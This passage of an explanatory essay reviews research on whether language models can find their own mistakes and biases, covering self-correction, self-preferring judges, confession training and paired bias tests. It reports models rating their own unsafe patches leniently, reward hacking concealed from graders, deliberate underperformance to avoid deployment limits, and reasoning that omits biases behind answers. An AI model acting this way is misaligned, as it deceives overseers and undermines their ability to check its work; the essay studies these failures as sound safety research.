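Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use for fine-tuning. People who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several collections of training examples. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none, and 95 percent of examples had at most one. In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170.

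To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning, and its average blind spot fell by 76 percent. Over 98 percent of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model corrected itself more often than before on mathematics problems. On the school problems, its accuracy rose from 2 to 36 percent when the error was in its own text and fell from 65 to 56 percent when the error was in the user's message. That fall accounts for a small part of the reduction in the blind spot.

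Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own text than with errors in text from elsewhere. Today's strongest models are generally reasoning models, so they may be much less prone to this blind spot than the 14 models in Tsui's average.

Tsui also found part of the mechanism. In two models, the average activations differed in a consistent way depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's text. Subtracting this difference from Llama's activations while it processed its own error raised its accuracy on the school problems from 2 to 26 percent, while a random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work through some other mechanism.

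### Errors that the models really made

The 64.5 percent figure comes from planted errors, many of them simple, so it doesn't estimate how many of its real mistakes a model could catch. To measure that, Tsui took errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, depending on the model and the collection of errors. Leaving the competition-level problems out of one collection raised the share caught there only to between 10.5 and 12.5 percent.

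For these small models, at least, about nine in ten real errors went uncorrected even when they seemed to be someone else's. The model made these errors despite whatever it knows, whereas it might never have made a planted one. If a false belief caused the error, the model will probably accept the same claim from a user. Tsui treats the low figures as a minimum, because a model may fail to correct a user's mistake even when it has the knowledge to do so. A larger model might also catch more.

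People seem to benefit more from seeing their own answer presented as someone else's. Trouche and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked people to solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. The participants then judged arguments on the same problems that were presented as other people's, though one was their own. Among those who didn't notice the switch, 56 percent in one experiment and 58 percent in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their answer had been invalid, so they weren't just being contrary.

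These figures aren't directly comparable with Tsui's. Trouche and colleagues counted rejected arguments, including good ones, while Tsui counted wrong answers that the model then corrected, and rejecting an argument is easier than finding the right answer. Still, many of these people were able to see a fault in their reasoning but didn't look for it until the reasoning was presented as someone else's. The same change wasn't enough to get the small models to correct most of their errors.

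### Do models favour their own answers?

Developers often use a model to judge answers from several models, including itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models judging news summaries could distinguish their own text from other text to some degree, and that the better they recognised it, the more they favoured it.

A model that writes better summaries than other models should rate its own higher. To separate favouritism from merit, researchers need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three outside models, called "gold" judges, as that measure. This helps if the outside judges are right, but different models share many of their errors.

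Even a perfect answer key leaves another problem, according to Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A judge that failed a mathematics problem may later choose its own wrong solution over a right one simply because it can't tell which is right. It might have chosen anyone's wrong solution. So the researchers replaced the judge's wrong or inferior answer with one from another model, set it against the same better answer, and calculated

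excess = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer).

On one set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own inferior answer 39.1 percent of the time, but it also favoured other models' inferior answers about 32 percent of the time, a difference of only 6.8 percentage points. When Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this comparison, poor judging explained 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some self-preference remained for models such as Google's Gemma 2 9B, which still had a difference of 22.9 points.

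This largely rules out the judges favouring answers because they are their own, but Llama still preferred its own inferior answer in nearly two out of five cases, which is a poor sign for a model's ability to find its own errors. The comparison may also subtract too much to measure that ability. If a judge favours another model's answer because it made the same mistake itself, the calculation counts their shared false belief as ordinary poor judging.

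### Eight doctors' assistants mark each other's work

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on 620 questions that practising physicians had asked. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

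First place is rank 1, so a positive number means a model placed its answer higher than the others did. Because all the models rank the same answer, writing a good one does not by itself raise a model's bias score. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 percent of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it highly, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B wrote the weakest answers and usually ranked them low, yet it placed them 0.32 places higher than the others did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so by nearly three.

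A model that ranks its own answer higher than the other seven judges do isn't necessarily mistaken, because the other judges could be wrong. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet check the ranks one by one. But if every model had placed its own answer correctly, those places would have averaged 4.5, because the eight answers fill places 1 to 8. The published results imply an average of 3.4, so the models overrated their own answers on the whole. As with the students who rated themselves less biased than their classmates, nobody can tell from the average which models were wrong.

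When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, in a test on 200 questions, the bias barely changed, falling from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the list of marking criteria also made little difference. Judges also favoured answers from their own company's models, but this average includes each judge's own answers, so it can't separate a preference for the company's other models from a preference for the judge's own answers.

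The researchers suspect that the judges respond to a familiar style or to preferred kinds of evidence. A model that favours answers listing every possible drug interaction will tend to write such answers and then reward them, and it could do this without recognising its own work. The effect that Roytburg and colleagues found also remains, because a model that is wrong about a treatment will rank its own mistaken answer higher than better-informed judges would. The two studies also tested different generations of models, so the newer result doesn't overturn the older one.

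The measured size of self-preference depends on the method. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated selections that they and other models had made. At first, some seemed to rate their own selections higher. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The apparent favouritism disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that hardly distinguished good selections from bad ones.

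The cause of a bias matters less for finding it than its effect does. A model that checks its own answer applies the same preferences that shaped the answer, so it's likely to approve of the features an outsider would question.

### Rating an action that one has just taken

Self-preference involves a choice between answers. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) came closer to Tsui's experiment: they kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They asked ten models to rate code or other actions for correctness or risk, with the action placed either in the user's message, as an unattributed proposal, or in the model's own earlier output.

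In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated them, and the software's tests were run to check which patches worked. When a patch appeared in a user's message, models rated a working patch above a failing one in 99 percent of comparisons. The figure fell to 89 percent when the model rated a patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, and to 92 percent when it rated the patch in its next reply. In both cases, ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones, which made errors harder to spot.

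In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action in a new conversation, but at 0 when the action was its own. In another setting, when a patch had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code, models were five times as likely to approve it if it was their own.

As in the medical study, simply naming the author had little effect. Telling a model that it had written an insecure patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. What mattered was that the action came from the model's own side of the conversation. The unusual format can't explain this by itself, because in the coding tests the effect often disappeared when the researchers put another model's code in the same place. (It did sometimes appear with other people's actions in tests where models operated a computer.)

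That seems to conflict with Tsui's results, where planted errors were enough to produce a large blind spot, but the tasks were different. Tsui didn't ask the models to check anything, only to continue, and most had learned to continue smoothly. Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating, so their models had to evaluate the work, but they rated it too generously. This difference may also explain why reasoning models did well on Tsui's test, while more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found.

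A developer can avoid the leniency fairly easily by copying the action into a new conversation and asking for a rating there. But a developer who tests a model only on a fixed set of other people's actions could miss the problem, because the model may rate those accurately.

Differences in the models and tasks may explain the gap between a rating of 99 percent in new conversations and the 4 to 11 percent of real errors that small models caught in Tsui's experiment. Several of the models that rated patches were much stronger than those small models, and they only had to rate failing patches lower than working ones, not repair them. A low rating may be enough to find an error. Copying the action into a new conversation still can't help when the model would misjudge it the same way there.

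### Paying a model to confess

A model that does notice a fault may have an incentive not to mention it, because the reward model used in training may give a lower score to an answer that discloses a shortcut than to one that hides it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive.

After the model answers, it is asked to report on its own answer. The report lists the explicit and implied instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything that was unclear. A separate reward model scores this "confession" only for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

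In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" after the first sentence, which has 11 words, and labels the following sentences the same way. In the confession, it writes that it didn't meet the requirement and that the first sentence doesn't seem to have 12 words.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why training should favour honest confessions even if the reward model is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of passing the tests by a trick. Training will favour the trick. A lie in the model's confession might also succeed half the time. But the trick is easy to explain, and the explanation is easy to check. If an honest confession succeeds more than half the time, training will favour honesty.

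They tested this with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. As training went on, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers with false labels like those in the letter. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

OpenAI reports that a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained in this way broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases, on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of them, for example, it would have left about 9 percent of its failures unconfessed.

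### Not knowing or not telling

OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise found that a model was more likely to leave out a failure caused by confusion than an intentional one. On this evidence, the separate reward works fairly well at getting models to report the failures they know about, and most of the failures they still leave out are ones they haven't recognised.

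One test fits the pattern less well. In it, the model learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50 percent, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. It seemed to get worse at reporting this after confession training. In most of the failures the researchers read, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay under the limit. These were borderline cases, and they don't show whether the model could have given the reason.

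The reward also has a weakness that could make a model seem unaware of faults it is withholding. The reward model has no list of the real faults, so it can check a confessed fault much more easily than a claim that there are none, which is about as hard to verify as the answer itself. A model could still earn a good score if it withheld only the faults that the reward model was unlikely to find. Nothing in OpenAI's results suggests that this happened often, but the training gives no strong incentive against it.

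The results also don't establish that a confession depends on inside information. The model that confesses can draw on the activations that produced its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down, and Barak and colleagues wonder how much this helps. They propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers. This would reverse the outsider comparison by keeping the observer the same and changing the model whose answers it judges.

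A bias is hard to confess in this format because the model assesses its answer against a list of requirements that it draws up itself, and it may never consider a fault outside that list. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might honestly answer the questions people ask but not those they "did not know to ask for". If Claude Sonnet 4 had to confess after a loan decision, it might list fair treatment as a requirement and report in good faith that it had complied, since it would have seen only one version of the application.

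The researchers' own comparison also supports this. They used tests in which an observer has to work out, among other things, whether a hint or a bias influenced a model's answer. In many cases, an observer who read the model's confession did worse than one who read the reasoning it wrote before answering. This didn't surprise the researchers, because they had designed confessions to report wrongdoing, and a model can follow all its instructions while something irrelevant shifts its answer.

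## Can an agent find its biases by running tests on itself?

An agent can test itself for a bias by deciding two versions of a case that differ in one feature, and repeating this with enough pairs to tell a pattern from chance. It doesn't need to notice anything about how it judges, because the evidence consists entirely of its decisions. The test can therefore find an influence that the agent sincerely denies.

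### Counting flips in both directions

In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of each application that differed only in the applicant's religion. Only the pairs where it approved one version and rejected the other can reveal a bias in either direction.

Suppose the model is given 2,500 pairs and approves only the minority-religion version in 224 of them and only the other version in 131. These counts are illustrative, but they fit the published effect. The difference is 93 approvals, or 3.7 percent of the pairs.

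If religion made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 355 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 177.5 by about √355/2, or 9.4. Here the larger count exceeds 177.5 by 46.5, almost five times as much. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, turns this comparison into a single number. With b flips one way and c the other, it is

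(b − c)² / (b + c) = 93² / 355 ≈ 24.4.

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of 24 less than one time in a million.

The test is this sensitive because it compares each application with its own twin, which cancels out the large differences in income and credit history between applicants. The published confidence interval for the effect, 0.4 to 7.0 points, comes from a formula meant for two separate groups. With the illustrative counts, a formula for pairs gives 2.2 to 5.2 points.

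No single pair could have revealed the bias. In 2,145 of the 2,500 pairs, the answer doesn't flip. In another 224, it flips in favour of the minority religion, but the model couldn't confidently attribute any one of these flips to bias, because its answers also vary somewhat from run to run. The 131 flips in the other direction are a rough estimate of how many would occur by chance. If chance produces equally many in each direction, it accounts for 131 of the 224, or 58 percent, so any one of them is more likely due to chance than to religion.

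### Choosing what to test

Someone has to suspect that religion affects the decisions before they would think to vary it. Arcuschin and colleagues also automated this step of choosing which features to test. Their program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads those 30 applications and proposes features that might affect a decision, without seeing any of the tested model's answers. It also describes how to add each feature to an application and how to remove it. A cheaper model writes the paired versions, and another model checks that each pair differs only in the intended feature. That check removed 42 percent of the candidate features.

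The tested model then decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning, which another model reads. The researchers were looking for hidden influences, so they dropped any feature that the tested model cited as a reason in more than 30 percent of either its answers to the original applications or the flipped pairs. Claude cited religion in 12.4 percent of the flipped pairs, so they kept religion.

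Among 100 features that have no effect, about five would pass a test at the usual 5 percent level by chance. The researchers therefore divide 5 percent by the number of features, so with 100 features, each needs a result that chance would produce only once in 2,000 tests. They also test in stages, starting with 200 applications and doubling the number each time, and drop features that are unlikely to pass. This saves about a third of the cost.

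Because the threshold is strict, the method misses small biases. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, it can reliably detect only shifts of at least about 4 or 5 points. An agent that tested just one feature wouldn't need the stricter threshold. But with 200 pairs, it would still have a good chance of detecting a shift only if the shift were at least about 9 points, and many people don't make 200 comparable decisions in a year.

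### Biases that nobody had listed

The search confirmed gender and race biases that other researchers had found by hand, and found some new ones. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B chose job candidates 4.0 points more often when their résumés mentioned Spanish, though the job didn't require it. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal language. In one pair of applications, the larger Gemma model approved a $73,937 holiday loan when the applicant wrote formally, but labelled it a "significant red flag" when the same applicant wrote casually.

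To test the method, the researchers planted 20 biases in Gemma's instructions, each in both directions, and told the model not to mention them in its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 and identified the direction of each of those correctly. It missed the other six because the model that read the reasoning mistook ordinary financial arguments for an admission of the bias.

But these were only biases that o3 could propose, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a feature no model proposes is never tested. The shoppers who preferred the right-hand pair of stockings could easily have tested themselves by rearranging the table, but first they would have had to consider position a plausible reason for their preference. People can add their own candidates to the list, and strange candidates may be more useful than sensible ones.

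### Reasons that leave out the cause

An agent's written reasoning can omit the biases that affect its answers, so reading it can't replace running thousands of pairs, though it would take much less work. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A, or suggested an answer in the prompt. The models shifted towards the favoured option and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the cue. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

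Models that reason at length before answering mention what influenced their answers more often, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

Researchers planted those cues, but the loan experiments show the same omission with details that real applications might contain. In one pair, a janitor reports an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 found the income implausible for a janitor and suspected fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan. Across 1,490 such pairs, the applicant's ethnicity shifted approvals by 6.0 points, and Claude cited it in only 1.7 percent of the flipped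 cases.

This search discarded the features a model mentioned, but an agent looking for its own biases shouldn't. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it, in one case as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The filter counts that as citing the feature. But a model can call a detail irrelevant and still respond to it, and only the paired decisions would show whether it does.

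### Guessing the result of a test

A model might be able to estimate how it would answer an altered question without answering it. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) notes that language models without outside tools have to estimate their own behaviour, because they can't run themselves the way a computer program can run a copy of itself.

Language models are bad at predicting how a change to a problem will affect their answers, even in simple cases. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a school mathematics problem that both answered correctly with 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. Each model was also shown both versions and asked whether the change would affect its answer, and each said no.

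In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and it used a loop in two of five attempts. When the prompt also asked for helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", it used a loop in all five. Claude had wrongly predicted that it would add the variables without changing its method, as a programmer probably would.

If an edit changes a model's answer 5 percent of the time, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95 percent of the time without distinguishing between cases. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much each model improved on such a fixed guess. The models did somewhat better than the fixed guess. When predicting whether an edit would change their answer, some smaller models improved on it more than several of the strongest ones did. A separate helper model, which wrote edits for the researchers'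 training data, also often misjudged which ones would change an answer, so the researchers had it try each edit and revise the failures.

Looking at a model's activations doesn't replace the experiment either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour in it. Three tools for interpreting activations didn't improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the prompt feature being edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

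The same kinds of tools have helped with implanted quirks, which tend to show up as a topic unrelated to the conversation. But a natural bias responds to something that is in the conversation, such as the applicant's religion. Even on implanted quirks, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AI investigator did best with tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

### Checks that come with a rule

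The paired loan applications can't show which decision was wrong. Consistency checks can sometimes do better, because they use a rule for how two answers must be related. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for tasks where people can't verify the answers. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some years, which a record can't do. A model for bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers had added a crime to his criminal record.

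Neither a person nor the model needs to be good at chess or law to spot these mistakes. The model could generate the variants, answer them in separate conversations and compare the results itself.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to forecasts. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, a trader could guarantee a profit by betting against both. The researchers measured inconsistency by how much the trader could gain. Models with smaller violations also tended to forecast more accurately, so a model could roughly estimate its reliability before any outcome is known. But errors that cancel out, like the picnic planner's, still pass the check.

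### Asking "could you be wrong?"

Asking a single question is a much easier self-test. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to assign 14 words to either Sara or John. It gave Sara all seven words about home and family and John all seven about work. When Hills then asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. Hills got similar results across more than ten runs of each example, and other companies' models behaved comparably.

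The question brought out something that the first answer had left out. But anyone who reads the two lists in this example can see the pattern of bias, whereas a single loan decision contains no such pattern. Hills also gives only a demonstration and doesn't measure how often the criticism is right, so a model that reported stereotyping after any answer would appear to do just as well on these examples.

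The question works better as a way to come up with things to test. Language models have a known bias towards inaction in moral dilemmas. When Hills gave ChatGPT such a dilemma and then asked the question, it listed more familiar biases. When Hills asked again, it named the bias towards inaction, along with many others. This gives the model a list of possible biases to test, like o3's list of features, but doesn't show which of them affected its answer.

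The question also helps people with estimates. Hills describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people answered a factual question, considered how they might be wrong, and then answered again. Combining the two answers brought roughly ten times the benefit of combining the first with an ordinary second guess. Thinking of objections makes the second error less like the first, so the two partly cancel. If someone guesses 30 years too late and then 10 years too early, the average is only 10 years too late, but if both guesses are 30 years too late, averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

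### Hiding the answer from oneself

Paired tests are harder for people to run on themselves than for models. A manager who has just rejected a job application will remember it when it comes back under another name. A model that starts a new conversation normally has no memory of the first version, so it can judge each version afresh and repeat the test thousands of times if necessary.

People can instead hide the information that might sway them. Physicists tend to look hard for mistakes when a result surprises them and to stop looking when it matches their expectations, so they use blind analysis, in which they finish their checks before they see the result. When Fermilab, a US laboratory, measured the magnetism of the muon (a heavier relative of the electron), two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency. The team could fully analyse its data, but every result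 was off by an unknown amount until the members voted to reveal the frequency.

Researchers on Fermilab's Muon g-2 experiment analyzed their data without knowing the exact frequency of their clock, which hid the true result from them. When they learned the frequency in 2021, their value agreed closely with one from another laboratory about two decades earlier. They couldn't have adjusted the analysis to make the two match, because they couldn't see how far apart the values were. Hiding the frequency couldn't have protected them from an error in their magnetic measurements, which would have affected the result whether or not anyone knew the answer.

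Blinding prevents a bias but doesn't measure it. To find out whether pupils' names affect the marks, a teacher could ask a colleague to hide the names on a random half of the essays. After marking them all, the teacher would compare good pupils' average marks with names hidden and names visible, and do the same for weak pupils. The colleague doesn't need to judge the essays.

### Keeping score

Scored forecasting provides the tally that people rarely keep on their own. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so overconfidence quickly raises the average.

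In *Training for Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and then got detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first session's feedback, so one round was apparently enough to show them the bias. But they got only modestly better at some related tasks and no better at two others, so they may have learned to correct their answers to one kind of question without learning that they were overconfident in general.

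*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that, over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning made people 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained forecasters. The training included advice to look up how often similar events had happened before. Scoring alone can't explain the advantage, since the untrained forecasters were also competing for good scores.

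### A model investigates itself

In the loan experiments, other models designed and ran the tests, and Claude only supplied decisions. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to a model testing itself. They built a system in which an investigator model looks for odd behaviour in a target model's answers, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, claiming that a function produced numbers up to 9 when they went up to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake dropped to 1 in 30 attempts. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

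Claude Opus did most of the investigating, but in one run the large open model Qwen3.5 397B investigated itself. The system doesn't depend on the investigator's opinion of why something happened, because the edited prompts produce measurable results whichever model wrote them. A model can therefore run a valid experiment on its own bias.

The bias can interfere earlier, when the model selects what to investigate. The system first prompts the investigator to identify unexpected behaviours, and a model may not flag an answer it would have given itself. Qwen carried out the investigation, but the researchers supplied a scoring guide and a pool of 185 examples to show it what to look for. They describe this as the part that took the most manual work.

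These experiments are also better at detecting large effects on particular prompts than slight leanings. With 30 answers to each version of a prompt, chance can easily produce a difference of 13 percentage points. Reliably detecting a shift of 3.7 points on one prompt would take roughly 2,900 answers to each version, if the model approves about half the time. An investigation costs only a dollar or two, so a model could collect more answers, but it would need a reason to collect them for that feature.

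Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen on the results of its own investigations. Afterwards it predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. Training it to explain its behaviour in its own words worked less well. Its accuracy in reporting whether a planted hint had swayed it rose from 59 to 68 percent, but on more varied behaviour its confident explanations often misled the stronger models that relied on them. When two smaller models were trained on the same kind of data, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own, which suggests that they had learned from the experiments and not from any special access to their own workings.

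### Auditing a copy

A simpler method is to have a fresh copy of a model check the first copy's work. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), one copy of Anthropic's Fable 5 analysed an experiment and concluded that the control condition was clean. A second copy, in a separate conversation, read all the data and found a drift that the first had missed because it had read only part of the data. A later copy wrote its own program to recalculate the results. All the headline numbers matched, but the copy found cases that the original program did not cover.

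Copies are good at catching this sort of oversight because one copy may avoid a mistake that another makes. They are less reliable at catching a tendency they share. The researchers warn that all the copies might overlook the same kind of violation, and they had a model from a different company repeat two of the main analyses.

*Gym-Anything* (2026) compares an audit by the model that built a set of computer tasks with an audit by a different model. Both models found the main fault, which was that three of the five tasks relied on data nobody had loaded. The different model also found three other problems, including a file in the wrong folder. This is only one example, and a second run of the first model might have found some of those problems too.

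Two other comparisons tested whether models are lenient towards their own work. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), two models found about as many planted defects in their own work as in each other's, but the test could only have detected a difference of about 17 points or more. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3 percent of its own scientific solutions for using shortcuts and 41.9 percent of other models'. Two outside auditors flagged only 21.6 percent of GPT-5.2's solutions, so GPT-5.2 may be a strict marker whose own solutions were better than the other models'.

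An example from the same study gives a good reason to run tests rather than read. One solution included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The AI auditor believed it, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

### Will it accept the result?

All these self-tests happened because a researcher arranged them. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments on what models do with more freedom. Without the instructions that normally tell them what they are, recent models could identify their company's model family but not their own version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of general ability. Recent models tended to underrate themselves.

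Variengien then gave models web access and the ability to run code so that they could measure their own abilities. The models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from finding out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date. That inference is reasonable, but anyone who knew the date could make it without testing what the model can do. Ability should be easier to test than bias, since many problems have known answers. Variengien suspects that models form their picture of themselves mainly from what the training text says about older models.

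Models also don't always revise their estimates when they receive evidence they didn't seek. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model tested was overconfident about which tasks it would complete. After experiencing failures, some models lowered their estimates of their chances of success and made much better decisions about which tasks to attempt, but others didn't.

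People can be just as unwilling to revise their views of themselves. Most of the Stanford students who learned that people overrate themselves stood by their self-ratings. But they had heard only about people in general, and a result about oneself ought to be harder to dismiss.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), researchers ran AI agents without giving them a task, and one decided to study its own predictability. It predicted that its next action would be to send a message, but it reread its notes about itself instead. The agent recorded the failure, then concluded that its "meta-action was consistent with my nature", because it had consulted itself before dealing with the outside world. It would also have counted sending the message as a success, so neither outcome could have changed its view of itself.

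## What if the bias has shaped the standard used to look for it?

The AI agent that studied its own predictability had set itself a test it could not fail. An agent that chooses its own standard can easily do this by accident. Suppose the owner of the kitchen scale has no certified weight. They weigh a stone, label the stone "520 g", and weigh it again a month later to check the scale's accuracy. The display shows 520 g, so the scale passes. It would have passed with any constant error, because the label contains the same error as the reading.

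The general worry is an argument in four steps:

1. To find a bias in its judgements, an agent has to compare them with a standard.
2. The agent accepts a standard only if it seems right by the agent's own judgement.
3. If the bias governs that judgement too, the agent will accept a standard that its biased answers meet.
4. The biased answers then pass the check, and the bias stays hidden.

In *The bias paradox*, Mugg and Khalidi raise this problem for people in general. If we are not rational, how could we tell, since we would have to use our reasoning to find out? The first two steps of the argument are hard to deny. The third applies only if the bias has shaped the standard used to look for it, which is a factual question that has to be answered for each bias.

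### Could everyone's reasoning be faulty?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used a similar idea to defend human reason. He argued in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* that it cannot be. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the paper in September 1981 with comments by Kahneman, Tversky, Nisbett and many others.

*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) sets out Cohen's argument that no experiment could show that people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen calls their competence, breaks the rules of good reasoning. Cohen thinks these rules get their authority from intuitions about particular cases. To find the rules, a theorist collects these intuitions and looks for the simplest set of rules that fits most of them. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence would collect the same intuitions and treat them in the same way, so the two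 must arrive at the same rules.

Cohen accepts that people make errors of reasoning, and compares them to the ungrammatical sentences that a fluent speaker sometimes produces through tiredness or a lapse of memory. On this view, people can discover their errors because they already have the right standard and have only failed to apply it, so a bias that had shaped everybody's standard would not be an error.

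Stich replies that the comparison with grammar works against Cohen. A Korean and a Frenchman have different grammars, and nobody asks which is correct. If people's competences in reasoning also differ, Cohen has to say whose competence sets the norm. If each person's competence were right for that person, any foolish inference would be correct for somebody. If the majority decided, it would be correct to predict Julie's grades without allowing for how weakly early reading predicts them, since most people predict that way.

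### Bad rules that survive reflection

A year before Cohen's paper, Stich and Nisbett's *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980) attacked a similar view held by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman thought people justify rules and particular inferences by adjusting each to fit the other. They drop a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule they won't give up. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium.

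Stich and Nisbett object that people can reach this state with a bad rule. Many gamblers expect a number to come up because it hasn't for a long time, and would endorse the general rule if asked. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, endorsed it in the 1874 edition of his textbook *Elements of Logic*, which teaches that when a face of a die has failed to appear in very many throws, its chances grow "stronger and stronger". Coppée's rule and his expectations about dice agreed, so comparing them would not have exposed the mistake.

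Another example comes from experiments on judging whether a treatment works:

| | Cured | Not cured | Share cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 581 | 83 | 87.5% |
| No treatment | 287 | 41 | 87.5% |

These figures give no reason to think the treatment helps. Many participants still concluded that it did, explaining that many people who had the treatment were cured. They correctly applied a rule they accepted, but the rule was wrong because it ignored the people who recovered without treatment.

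A defender of Goodman could say that these people hadn't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that they could often talk someone out of the gambler's fallacy by asking how past throws could affect the next one. But they also made a few people begin to doubt the right answer, by arguing that a fair coin gives about equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, so extra tails must follow a run of heads. Stich and Nisbett stopped there for moral reasons.

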